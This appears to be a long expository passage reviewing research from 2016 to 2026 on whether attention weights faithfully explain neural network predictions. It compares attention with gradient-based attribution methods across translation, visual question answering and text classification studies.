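Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied their method to an LSTM with attention, the kind of network their objection was about. Wu, Schuster and colleagues had built the network in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), with eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, joined by an attention module. They also wrote that the alignments produced by attention are "unstable when the network is deep".

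Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used a baseline in which all the word vectors were zero except those of the start and end markers. They then attributed the probability of each piece of the German output to the pieces of the English input. In their example, the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". Most of the credit for "und" went to "and", and most for "Morgen" went to "morning".

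The scores look plausible, as the attention grids of 2014 did, but that doesn't show they are faithful. The mathematics is a better reason to think they are, because the scores include what travels through all sixteen layers and add up to the change in the probability.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out another advantage of gradients for word alignment. A translation system computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word, so the weights are the same for two possible next words even if those words correspond to different source words. A gradient is computed from the probability of one particular next word, so it can differ between the two.

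They also measured how well several methods matched human alignments on 508 German–English sentence pairs. In their LSTM system, attention weights had an error rate of 42.8%. The gradient times the word vector did worse, at 47.5%, even though it counts every route. When they averaged the gradients over many copies of the sentence with random noise added to the word vectors, the error fell to 31.4%. Averaging the attention weights in the same way raised their error to 47.3%, so the noise alone doesn't explain the improvement.

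They didn't test integrated gradients, which averages gradients over inputs between the baseline and the sentence instead of inputs scattered around the sentence. Still, the result suggests that counting every route is of limited use if the gradient at the actual input is misleading. Averaging over several inputs may matter as much as counting every route.

### Questions about photographs

A clear early demonstration of what attention maps can miss came from a model that answers questions about images. The model, described in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017), uses an LSTM to process the question and a separate network to turn the image into a 14-by-14 grid of vectors. The LSTM's final state helps set two groups of attention weights over the grid, and the model uses each group to compute a weighted sum of the image vectors. A classifier then uses the two sums and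 the LSTM's final state to choose among 3,000 possible answers.

All of the attention weights are on the image, so no word of the question has a weight of its own. The words still affect the answer, both by steering these weights and by reaching the classifier directly through the LSTM's final state. An attention map can therefore show which part of the photograph the model drew on, but it can't rank the words of the question.

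In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to rank the words in questions about photographs. Their baseline kept the photograph and replaced the question with an empty one, so the scores measured only the question's effect on the answer. They left out cases where the model gave the same answer to the empty question, because there was no change in the answer to explain.

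For one photograph, the question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the model correctly answered "very". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The low score of "symmetrical" suggested that the word didn't affect the answer, and the researchers checked by changing the question. The model still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast the bricks were speaking.

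The same pattern appeared across the dataset. Words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had the highest scores, while nouns often had very low ones. Mudrakarta and colleagues ran three tests of what this implied.

First, they deleted every word from the questions except those that most often received the highest attribution. The model kept more than half of its original accuracy when "color" was the only word left, but it kept 44.3% with no question at all. The photograph alone was often enough to guess the answer, and "color" added only a little.

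They then replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A model that understood the questions should have changed its answer far more often.

The last test put phrases with no real content in front of the questions. Some contained words that the scores had marked as influential, while the control phrases did not.

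| Words placed before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| All three attacks combined | 19.0% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| All three controls combined | 46.9% |

The widely quoted fall from 61.1% to 19% is the combined effect of three phrases, each of which did less damage on its own. The control phrases show that almost any unfamiliar opening hurts this model. But the phrases chosen using the scores hurt it much more, which is good evidence that high-scoring words do influence the model.

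Mudrakarta and colleagues got a similar result with a model that answers questions about tables. Four phrases built from influential words cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while control phrases cut it only to 27.1%. They also studied a model that answers questions about a passage of text, using sentences that other researchers had designed to mislead such models. Sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question failed to mislead the model in 63% of cases, compared with 40% for the other sentences.

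These experiments test the scores by changing the input and observing the output, which is a stronger test than asking whether a heat map looks sensible. They didn't include plain gradients or leave-one-out, so another method might have found the same weaknesses. The researchers, two of whom had helped invent integrated gradients, chose the phrases by hand. These limitations matter little for the narrower comparison with attention, because the image model's attention weights didn't rank the question words.

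## The 2019 tests of attention weights against other measures of importance

In 2019 two groups tested attention weights on trained text classifiers. Jain and Wallace asked whether the weights identify the words that matter to the output. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the less demanding question of whether the weights identify the encoder vectors that matter, regardless of which words those vectors got their content from. Both groups also varied the encoder, so their results give some idea of how much of the problem comes from the recurrent routes.

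### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They trained models on twelve datasets. Seven require a choice between two labels, and their average text length ranges from 19 words for film-review sentences to about 2,000 for hospital discharge summaries. The other five cover question answering and entailment.

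Their main model was the bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. For contrast, they trained models with a non-mixing encoder, which computes each encoder vector from one word vector alone, so the vector contains no information about the other words.

They compared rankings of the words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average τ between attention weights and the other measures. A range covers the averages for different labels or, for bAbI, different tasks.

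| Dataset | Gradients, bidirectional LSTM | Gradients, non-mixing encoder | Leave-one-out, bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
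| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Type of anemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions about short stories (bAbI, three tasks) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

On IMDB, a τ of 0.37 means that attention weights and gradients put just under 70% of word pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. With the non-mixing encoder, they agreed on a little over 80%. Nearly all the correlations on the hospital notes were statistically significant, but in a text of 2,000 words even a weak correlation is significant.

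Gradients and leave-one-out correlated much more strongly with each other than either did with the LSTM's attention weights. On average, leave-one-out's correlation with gradients was more than 0.2 higher than its correlation with attention. The entailment task was the only exception.

### The cut gradient

Jain and Wallace cut the gradient computation at the attention module to hold the attention weights at the values shown in the heat map, so these gradients leave out the route through the attention scores. The gradients would therefore understate the importance of a word that matters mostly by drawing attention toward or away from other words, so the comparison could rate attention weights too low or too high.

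Leave-one-out has no such gap. Its correlations with the LSTM's attention weights were similar to or lower than the cut gradient's, except on the entailment task, so the cut probably isn't why the agreement looks poor. Leave-one-out also correlated more strongly with attention in the non-mixing encoder than in the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average.

A little algebra shows why the encoder should matter so much. The classifier works from the weighted sum r = Σ_s α_s h_s. If the encoder doesn't mix words, changing word t changes only h_t, and with the weights fixed, the gradient of r is

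α_t × ∂h_t/∂x_t

The word's attention weight multiplies its entire effect. Restoring the route through the attention scores doesn't change this. It adds the term

α_t × (h_t − r) × ∂e_t/∂x_t

where e_t is the word's attention score, and α_t is a factor here as well. Deleting the word and rescaling the remaining weights changes r by

α_t × (r − h_t) / (1 − α_t)

In a network of this kind, a word with a tiny weight normally has a tiny effect on any of these measures. Part of the 0.65 on IMDB comes from this arithmetic and would be there even if training had produced rather uninformative weights.

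With a recurrent encoder, word t can change every encoder vector, and the gradient with fixed weights becomes

Σ_s α_s × ∂h_s/∂x_t

The word's own weight now appears in only one term of a sum that may have hundreds. This is the 2017 argument in symbols, and it implies that attention will agree less with the other measures when the encoder mixes words. The correlation with gradients was lower with the LSTM on all twelve datasets.

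The contrast is clearest for classification, where Jain and Wallace found that models without a recurrent encoder performed about as well as models with one. In question answering, models without the encoder did much worse. The 0.84 on one of the bAbI tasks therefore comes from a model that is poor at the task, and an accurate explanation of such a model is of little use. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a similar non-mixing model on the simplest bAbI questions, and it got 42% right, against 99% for an LSTM.

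In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) found the same contrast in another set of hospital records. Their models predicted outcomes such as death within a year or readmission within 30 days. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with a bidirectional LSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 with a non-mixing encoder.

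### Is a low rank correlation so bad?

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. The IMDB reviews in this dataset average 179 words, and a review of that length has 15,931 pairs. If only ten of the words matter, 89% of the pairs contain two unimportant words, whose order is mostly noise. Two measures could therefore agree perfectly on the order of the ten important words and still have a low τ.

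Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness and gave a reasonable reply. Noise among unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and the correlation of attention with both measures in models that don't mix information between words. Yet those correlations were much higher.

The choice of statistic still makes a large difference. Mohankumar and colleagues thought τ misleading for the same reason and used Pearson correlation, in which the largest values count most. With an ordinary LSTM on IMDB, they found that attention had a correlation of 0.80 with gradients and 0.68 with integrated gradients. They trained their own models, so this isn't a direct recalculation of the 0.37, but it suggests that attention maps of film reviews identify the few most important words better than the lower figure implies. The correlations were much weaker for deciding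 whether two questions mean the same thing: 0.19 with gradients and −0.06 with integrated gradients.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) questioned the whole approach of testing attention weights against other measures. They retrained Jain and Wallace's LSTM design and compared its attention weights with five newer attribution methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for copies of the text with some words masked. On IMDB, integrated gradients had a τ of only 0.22 with attention, but 0.73 with DeepLIFT and 0.65 with LIME. On their own, these figures support the 2019 result.

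On the entailment task, however, integrated gradients agreed with DeepLIFT no better (0.25) than with attention (0.26). In DistilBERT, a small transformer, the attribution methods barely agreed with one another on any dataset, except for those that work in mostly the same way. On IMDB, the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT fell to 0.14. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, since nobody has established which of the other rankings is right.

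This is a good reason not to treat 0.37 as a score for attention weights. It is less of a problem for the comparison between encoders, because the same measures give consistently different results for each, in the direction that the equations predict.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace's other tests changed the attention weights but kept the rest of the network, including the encoder's vectors, unchanged. In the simpler test, they shuffled the weights among the positions of a text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had started with most of the weight.

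The review with the words "what a waste of time" was one of these. Shuffling its weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, but that was 60% of the original output of 0.01. When a classifier is very confident, large changes inside the network can produce small changes in probability.

The more elaborate test was a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly the same. Predicted probabilities could change by at most 0.01 for classifiers and 0.05 for question answering. The difference between two sets of weights was their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 when the weights are identical to about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. An optimizer adjusted several sets of weights at once, pushing them away from the originals and from one another, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the allowed change in output.

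For many texts, the search found weights that were almost as far from the original weights as possible. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two maps can't both correctly show which word was responsible.

Recurrent mixing explains part of this. In the two-word network from earlier, swapping the weights 0.1 and 0.9 changes the output from 1.09 to 1.01, because the recurrent step has already copied most of word 1 into the second position. Without that step, the same swap changes the output from 0.28 to 0.92. Similarly, Mohankumar and colleagues found that shuffling the weights in real models had a far larger effect after they had trained LSTMs to make the vectors at different positions less alike.

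The clearest exception came when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the output a lot, and the search could find only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in the notes are almost certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes when those words lose their weight. When the model predicted no diabetes, it wasn't relying on any such words, and very different weights gave much the same output.

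The rank correlations don't show this exception. The average τ with gradients was lower for positive cases (0.38) than for negative ones (0.47). This may be another effect of counting all pairs equally, since the notes average 1,858 words and the diagnosis may depend on only a few of them.

But mixing can't explain all of the results. In the study of clinical notes, most predictions stayed about the same under both shuffling and the search with every encoder, including the non-mixing one. The length of the notes may be a better explanation. They average between about 2,600 and 3,900 words, so the search can adjust thousands of weights to keep only one or a few output numbers in place, which gives it many ways to succeed. Several parts of a long note may also support the same answer, so it would hardly matter which of them gets the weight.

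Jain and colleagues also replaced the attention weights in the already trained LSTM with weights based on a logistic regression, which gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed coefficient. They computed the new weights from the sizes of those coefficients. For predicting death within a year, the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, compared with 0.74 for an LSTM trained without attention. For complications after knee surgery, it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The largest drop was for classifying patients' conditions, from 0.86 to 0.81.

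So attention clearly helped these models, but they didn't depend much on the particular weights they had learned. The replacement weights, however, came from a model that had learned which words predict the outcome, and two reasonable sets of weights for the same note may both be partly right.

Jain and Wallace conceded that a text might support several adequate explanations, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights their search found. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but based their reply on objections to these swapped weights.

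### Erasing vectors at the attention layer

To test attention weights separately from the encoder, Serrano and Smith set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran only the last part of the network. Each vector kept whatever the encoder had mixed into it. If high weights indicate important vectors, erasing the vectors with the highest weights should change the output most.

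They did this with 24 models across four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions sorted into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Half the models followed the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, in which the final attention layer weighs sentences, and half had a single attention layer over all the words. They tested each design with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder and no encoder. At the word level, the convolutional encoder mixes each word with at most two neighbors on either side.

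The tests of single vectors were fairly favorable to attention. Erasing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two vectors had nearly equal weights. But the size of a weight was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random vector's weight by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost the same effect.

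In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted label for only about one text in ten. This is surprising because the documents are short, averaging between four and sixteen sentences. Serrano and Smith pointed out that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic, in which case erasing one of them would not change the label.

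They therefore kept erasing vectors, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted label changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random order and two rankings based on gradients. One used the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much the model's confidence in that label would rise if the vector had a larger weight. The other multiplied this gradient by the attention weight.

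The attention ranking usually beat the random order but did clearly worse than the gradient ranking. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking was first to change the label at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking. In ten of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of all test texts.

The appendix, however, reports that when only one vector was erased, the vector ranked first by gradient changed the label less often than the one ranked first by attention in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient ranking's advantage must therefore have come from texts that needed several erasures. The vector ranked first by the product of gradient and attention weight changed the label more often than the one ranked first by attention in every model.

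The test also favors gradients somewhat, because it counts changes in the predicted label and the gradient ranking is computed for that label, while attention weights aren't tied to any label. A vector may rightly get a large weight because it is strong evidence for a different rating, and erasing it would then only raise the model's confidence in its prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that attention could do better under a looser definition of importance.

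### Recurrent, convolutional and no encoder

The encoders differed most clearly in the models with one attention layer over all the words. When these models had a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a very large share of the hundreds of vectors before the label changed. The label changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, even the worst of the four rankings required erasing more than half of the vectors for only 12.4% of the Amazon reviews.

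Their explanation was that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few telling words over many positions. If a Yahoo question mentions "basketball", erasing the vector at that word has little effect when dozens of other vectors still carry traces of it. This is good evidence that the recurrent routes carry enough information to preserve a decision, which the 2017 argument had left open. The models' accuracies differed too little to explain the contrast. On Yahoo Answers, accuracy was 75.5% with the recurrent encoder, 73.1% with the convolutional one and 72.3% with no encoder.

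The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the hierarchical models. A plausible reason is that a document has few sentences, so a sentence and its neighbors may make up a large part of it.

The models without an encoder also changed their label sooner under random erasures, which suggests that their decisions were easier to change in general. Needing fewer erasures therefore doesn't by itself mean that attention ranks the vectors better. Comparing two rankings within the same model is more informative. Attention did about as well as the gradient ranking or better in models without an encoder, but always did worse in models with one.

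The routes argument explains why it is a mistake to print a vector's weight over a single word. It doesn't obviously explain why the weights rank the vectors themselves less well when the model has an encoder, because erasing vectors at the attention layer leaves the encoder's mixing untouched. Perhaps the encoder spreads the signal across many vectors and makes them nearly interchangeable, so that their weights no longer matter much, but Serrano and Smith didn't test this.

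### Weight and content

The weights fail to rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance for a simpler reason. A vector's effect depends on its content as well as its weight, which would be true even in a network with only one route from input to output.

For example, a classifier might label a three-sentence document "positive" when its total score is above zero. Each sentence's score is what the last layer would compute from that sentence's vector alone.

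| Sentence | Attention weight | Score alone | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.56, so the answer is "positive". Attention ranks sentence 1 first, but erasing it and rescaling the other weights raises the total to 1.25. Erasing sentence 2 instead lowers the total to about −0.06 and changes the answer. The gradient of the total with respect to each weight is the score in the third column, so ranking by gradient puts sentence 2 first. Multiplying each score by its weight gives the contributions in the last column, which may be why the product was often the most efficient ranking in Serrano and Smith's tests.

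Recent work on transformers finds the same gain from adding content to the weights, including the length of the vectors. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines each weight with the length and direction of the vector it multiplies, and predicts the effect of removing tokens better than raw attention does. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared the total attention each token received in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the gradients of the model's outputs. Over 85 documents, the average rank correlation was 0.534 for plain weights and 0.635 when they multiplied each weight by the size of the vector it brings in. (They used Spearman's coefficient, which usually comes out higher than Kendall's τ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2019.)

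Attention weights can contain much more information about importance than a heat map shows. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) describes a small network trained to predict, using only the attention weights in Llama 3.1 8B, how deleting a token from the model's reasoning would affect the likelihood of what remained. After training on 200 math problems, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the measured values on 1,000 others. But the network had to learn from actual deletions how to combine the weights from all the layers, and a person looking at an attention map doesn't know how to combine them.

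## The reply to those tests, and what an explanation must do, 2019 to 2022

In their reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the swapped weights, and to the conclusion that an attention map can't explain a prediction if very different weights would have produced the same prediction. They didn't dispute the rank correlations in the reply, although they had criticized them in an earlier blog post, which Jain and Wiegreffe recalled in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023).

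### Objections to the swapped weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that nobody had shown that any trained network would produce the weights Jain and Wallace had found. Jain and Wallace's search treated each weight as a free number and chose new weights for each text separately. In a trained network, the attention layer computes every weight from an encoder vector, and training adjusts this layer together with the rest of the network.

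The search was also easy. The classifier computes a score as a weighted average of one number per word, then converts it into a probability. If three words have the numbers 2, 1 and 0, putting all the weight on the middle word gives a score of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. An average IMDB review has 179 words. Its weights must add up to 1 and keep the score the same, which leaves 177 independent ways to vary them, as long as none becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore weren't surprised that the search succeeded.

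Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't refute it. Jain and Wallace agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. They also agreed that the whole attention model matters more than a single set of weights, but asked why, in that case, researchers print heat maps for a handful of examples.

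These objections weaken the swapped weights as evidence about what trained networks do. But the swaps still show that, for many texts, the output hardly depends on where the weight falls. For those texts, a reader who sees "waste" shaded would be wrong to conclude that the network would have judged the review differently with its attention elsewhere, even if training could not have produced the swapped weights.

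Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, took the first objection further. They relied on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires "surgical" interventions that change one variable while holding the other relevant variables fixed. They argued that such an intervention on attention weights is impossible because the weights depend on earlier layers, and that attention weights alone therefore can't causally explain a model's behavior. They left room for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

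This objection seems too strong. Jain and Wallace changed only the weights and kept the encoder's vectors fixed. Interventions usually cut a variable off from its normal causes. Holding a barometer's needle in place is a fair test of whether the needle affects the weather, even though air pressure normally moves it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the 2019 results, treating them as a reason to intervene on a model's attention instead of just looking at the weights.

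### Equal weights, random seeds and borrowed weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on text classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM. They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On AG News, where the task is to separate business news from world news, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the hockey and baseball posts, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942 respectively. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets.

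This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it does not defend the attention maps of those two classifiers. Attention was clearly useful for diabetes, where learned weights raised the F1 score from 0.706 to 0.775.

To find out how much attention weights normally vary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight more times from different random starting values. The weights stayed similar for film-review sentences but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's swapped weights for those patients less surprising. The variation also makes attention maps a less reliable way to learn about the disease, since a different random start would have highlighted other words, even though each map could still be faithful to its own network.

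Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that encodes each word separately. If the weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network. The table compares the simpler network's F1 scores with the LSTM's.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
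| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Single words, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Single words, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Single words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

On all four datasets, the simpler network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is the paper's best evidence for attention maps, because it shows that large weights tend to fall on words that are informative even without context. However, the LSTM had processed the whole text before setting the weights, so they may have carried some information about context to the simpler network.

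The diabetes column also supports the argument that attention weights leave out routes from input to output. A model that processed each word separately and weighted all words equally scored only 0.404. Adding attention raised the score to 0.699, and adding a recurrent encoder instead raised it to 0.706. An LSTM with equal weights can therefore pick out relevant information in long hospital notes and carry it to the output, even though its attention map would shade every word equally.

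### Networks trained to attend differently

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This addressed their own objection to the swapped weights, because a single trained attention layer had to produce the new weights for every text.

On each of the four datasets, at least one such network had an F1 score within 0.01 of the original's, although its attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of more than 0.4, where the maximum is about 0.69. On IMDB, a network with a divergence of 0.691 still scored 0.888. On Diabetes, however, the score fell from 0.775 to about 0.645 at the maximum divergence.

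Training did limit how far the weights could move without affecting the predictions. In a review that included the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, but the trained network still gave several words weights above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace's search had considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate, though they granted that the weights were also easy to manipulate in most of their own results.

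They also passed these networks' weights to the simpler network that processes each word separately. The next table gives F1 scores for networks trained with the same setting.

| Dataset | Original LSTM | LSTM trained to attend differently | Single words, that LSTM's weights | Single words, equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.503 | 0.404 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
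| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.863 |

The new weights were usually poor guides. On IMDB and the film-review sentences, they were worse than equal weights. Anemia was an exception, perhaps because a few telling words in the notes are hard to replace. The new weights there also differed less from the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the poor results as a sign that attention learned something meaningful about the words in ordinary training, and that the altered networks had lost it.

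But they confirmed that very different attention weights can accompany nearly the same predictions in some tasks. They wrote that this should give pause to researchers looking to attention for the single faithful account of how a model gets from input to output.

### Does this answer the routes argument?

When they presented the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter summarized their tests as three conditions for faithful attention: attention should be necessary to the network, it should be hard to manipulate, and its weights should work without context. A network could meet all three and still have a misleading attention map, because none requires an encoder vector to come mostly from the word at its position.

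The IMDB results even strengthen the argument. The LSTM trained to attend differently scored 0.905, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 with the same weights, because they fell on words that were weak evidence. Since the LSTM's last layer receives only the weighted sum, either the encoder had carried information from words that were stronger evidence to the heavily weighted positions, or some vectors with small weights had a large effect because of their content. In either case, the attention map is misleading about which words mattered.

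Wiegreffe and Pinter trained this network to have unusual weights, so it shows what the recurrent routes can do but doesn't show how much ordinary networks use them. The LSTM's original weights were good guides, so the usual attention map probably highlights many relevant words. It could still omit others whose influence travels through the encoder.

The two sides largely agreed about this. In their reply to the blog post, Jain and Wallace asked why anyone would expect attention weights to correspond to input words when the encoder mixes those words first. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) warned in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a short article for a general audience, that heat maps can mislead for this reason. In their illustration, the vector at "movie" comes 80% from that word and 20% from "the" and "good".

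### Degrees of faithfulness

Part of the remaining dispute was about what a faithful explanation has to do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers relied on unstated assumptions about faithfulness. They traced Jain and Wallace's tests to the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, if one text and one prediction can have two very different attention maps, the maps can't both reflect the model's reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests depend more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way.

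The second assumption is close to implementation invariance, the axiom that integrated gradients satisfies, and it has the same weakness because networks can compute the same function by different means, as the two-word networks described earlier do. The LSTMs that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend differently may also have worked differently from the originals, and their attention maps may accurately show which vectors they weighted most. If networks with matching predictions also depend on the same words, the differing maps are strong evidence against using attention to identify those words, but weaker evidence against using it to describe one step inside the network.

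Jacovi and Goldberg identified another assumption behind every heat map, that words contribute independently of one another. This assumption fails when one word determines the weight of another, and no method that gives each word a single score can show that interaction.

They thought researchers would always find counterexamples, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use. For example, attention might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

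Every useful explanation leaves something out, which weakens the objection that attention maps are incomplete and makes the amount they leave out more important. For example, there is more reason to trust the maps of models with a non-mixing encoder, where attention agreed much better with gradients.

Jacovi and Goldberg didn't provide a scale for measuring faithfulness, but called on other researchers to develop one. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe still considered the lack of a known correct explanation the main difficulty. They agreed that attention in LSTMs can be faithful under certain conditions, and that no single answer fits every case.

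### Attention and information about the output

In a later defense of attention, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) studied encoder vectors rather than input words. They asked whether the vectors with the largest weights carry the most information about the model's output. They measured this as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

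They collected the most heavily weighted vector from every test text, then the second most heavily weighted, and so on. For each rank, they sorted the vectors into clusters and estimated how much information the clusters carried about the output. They then compared the ranking by weight with the ranking by estimated information, using a version of Kendall's τ in which the largest weights count most. The average was 0.92 for bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention. For dot-product attention, the type used in transformers, it was 0.45 across all the encoders they tried.

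The 0.92 is much higher than the correlations from 2019, but it describes average ranks over a whole dataset, so the weights in any one text could still be in a poor order. Serrano and Smith, who erased vectors in individual texts, found attention much less reliable. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because giving a vector more weight makes the output depend on it more. Wen and colleagues added that the order is unreliable when weights are nearly equal. A function that tends to spread the weights further apart gave the same or a higher correlation in 85 of 99 models.

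Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on classifiers trained to attend differently, following Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. They saw this as evidence that attention is robust. But it also means that an ordinary network and an altered one can have quite different attention maps, make nearly the same predictions and both do well on this measure, so a high value can't show which map identifies the words that mattered. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they had linked the output only to the vectors entering the attention layer, and that explaining it in terms of the input would require further analysis.

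### Tasks with two texts

Attention may also matter more in tasks that compare two texts than in the classifiers that most of the dispute was about. For *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), researchers examined by hand 100 predictions with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights for each kind of task. The original weights usually made sense to them in both kinds. When the input was a single text, most predictions stayed correct after shuffling, though the weights no longer made sense. That wasn't true of tasks with two texts, and the paper concludes that attention does reflect the model's reasoning there.

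Bastings and Filippova point out that translation gets much worse with equal attention weights, while random ones barely affect text classification. Findings about classifiers may therefore not carry over to models that depend heavily on attention.

But a model can depend on its attention weights even if those weights don't show which words mattered. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent models, attention correlated with gradients about as weakly on entailment as on IMDB film reviews, and even more weakly on questions about CNN articles. An encoder that mixes information between words does so even when the task has no second text to compare them with.

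### Explanations for developers and for other people

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had overlooked an obvious alternative, attribution methods. Most of the papers seemed to be written for a model's developers and tried to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, which is what attribution methods were designed to do. Researchers were even testing attention by comparing it with gradients, which raises the question of why they didn't use the gradients instead. Attention is not much more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one extra line of code and one backward pass through the network.

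For this purpose, Bastings and Filippova's argument is hard to answer, but it doesn't make every attribution method better than attention. In Ding, Xu and Koehn's word-alignment test, for example, the plain gradient times the word vector did worse than attention. Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular method and acknowledged that some had proved unreliable. They also thought the role of attention inside a model was worth studying for its own sake.

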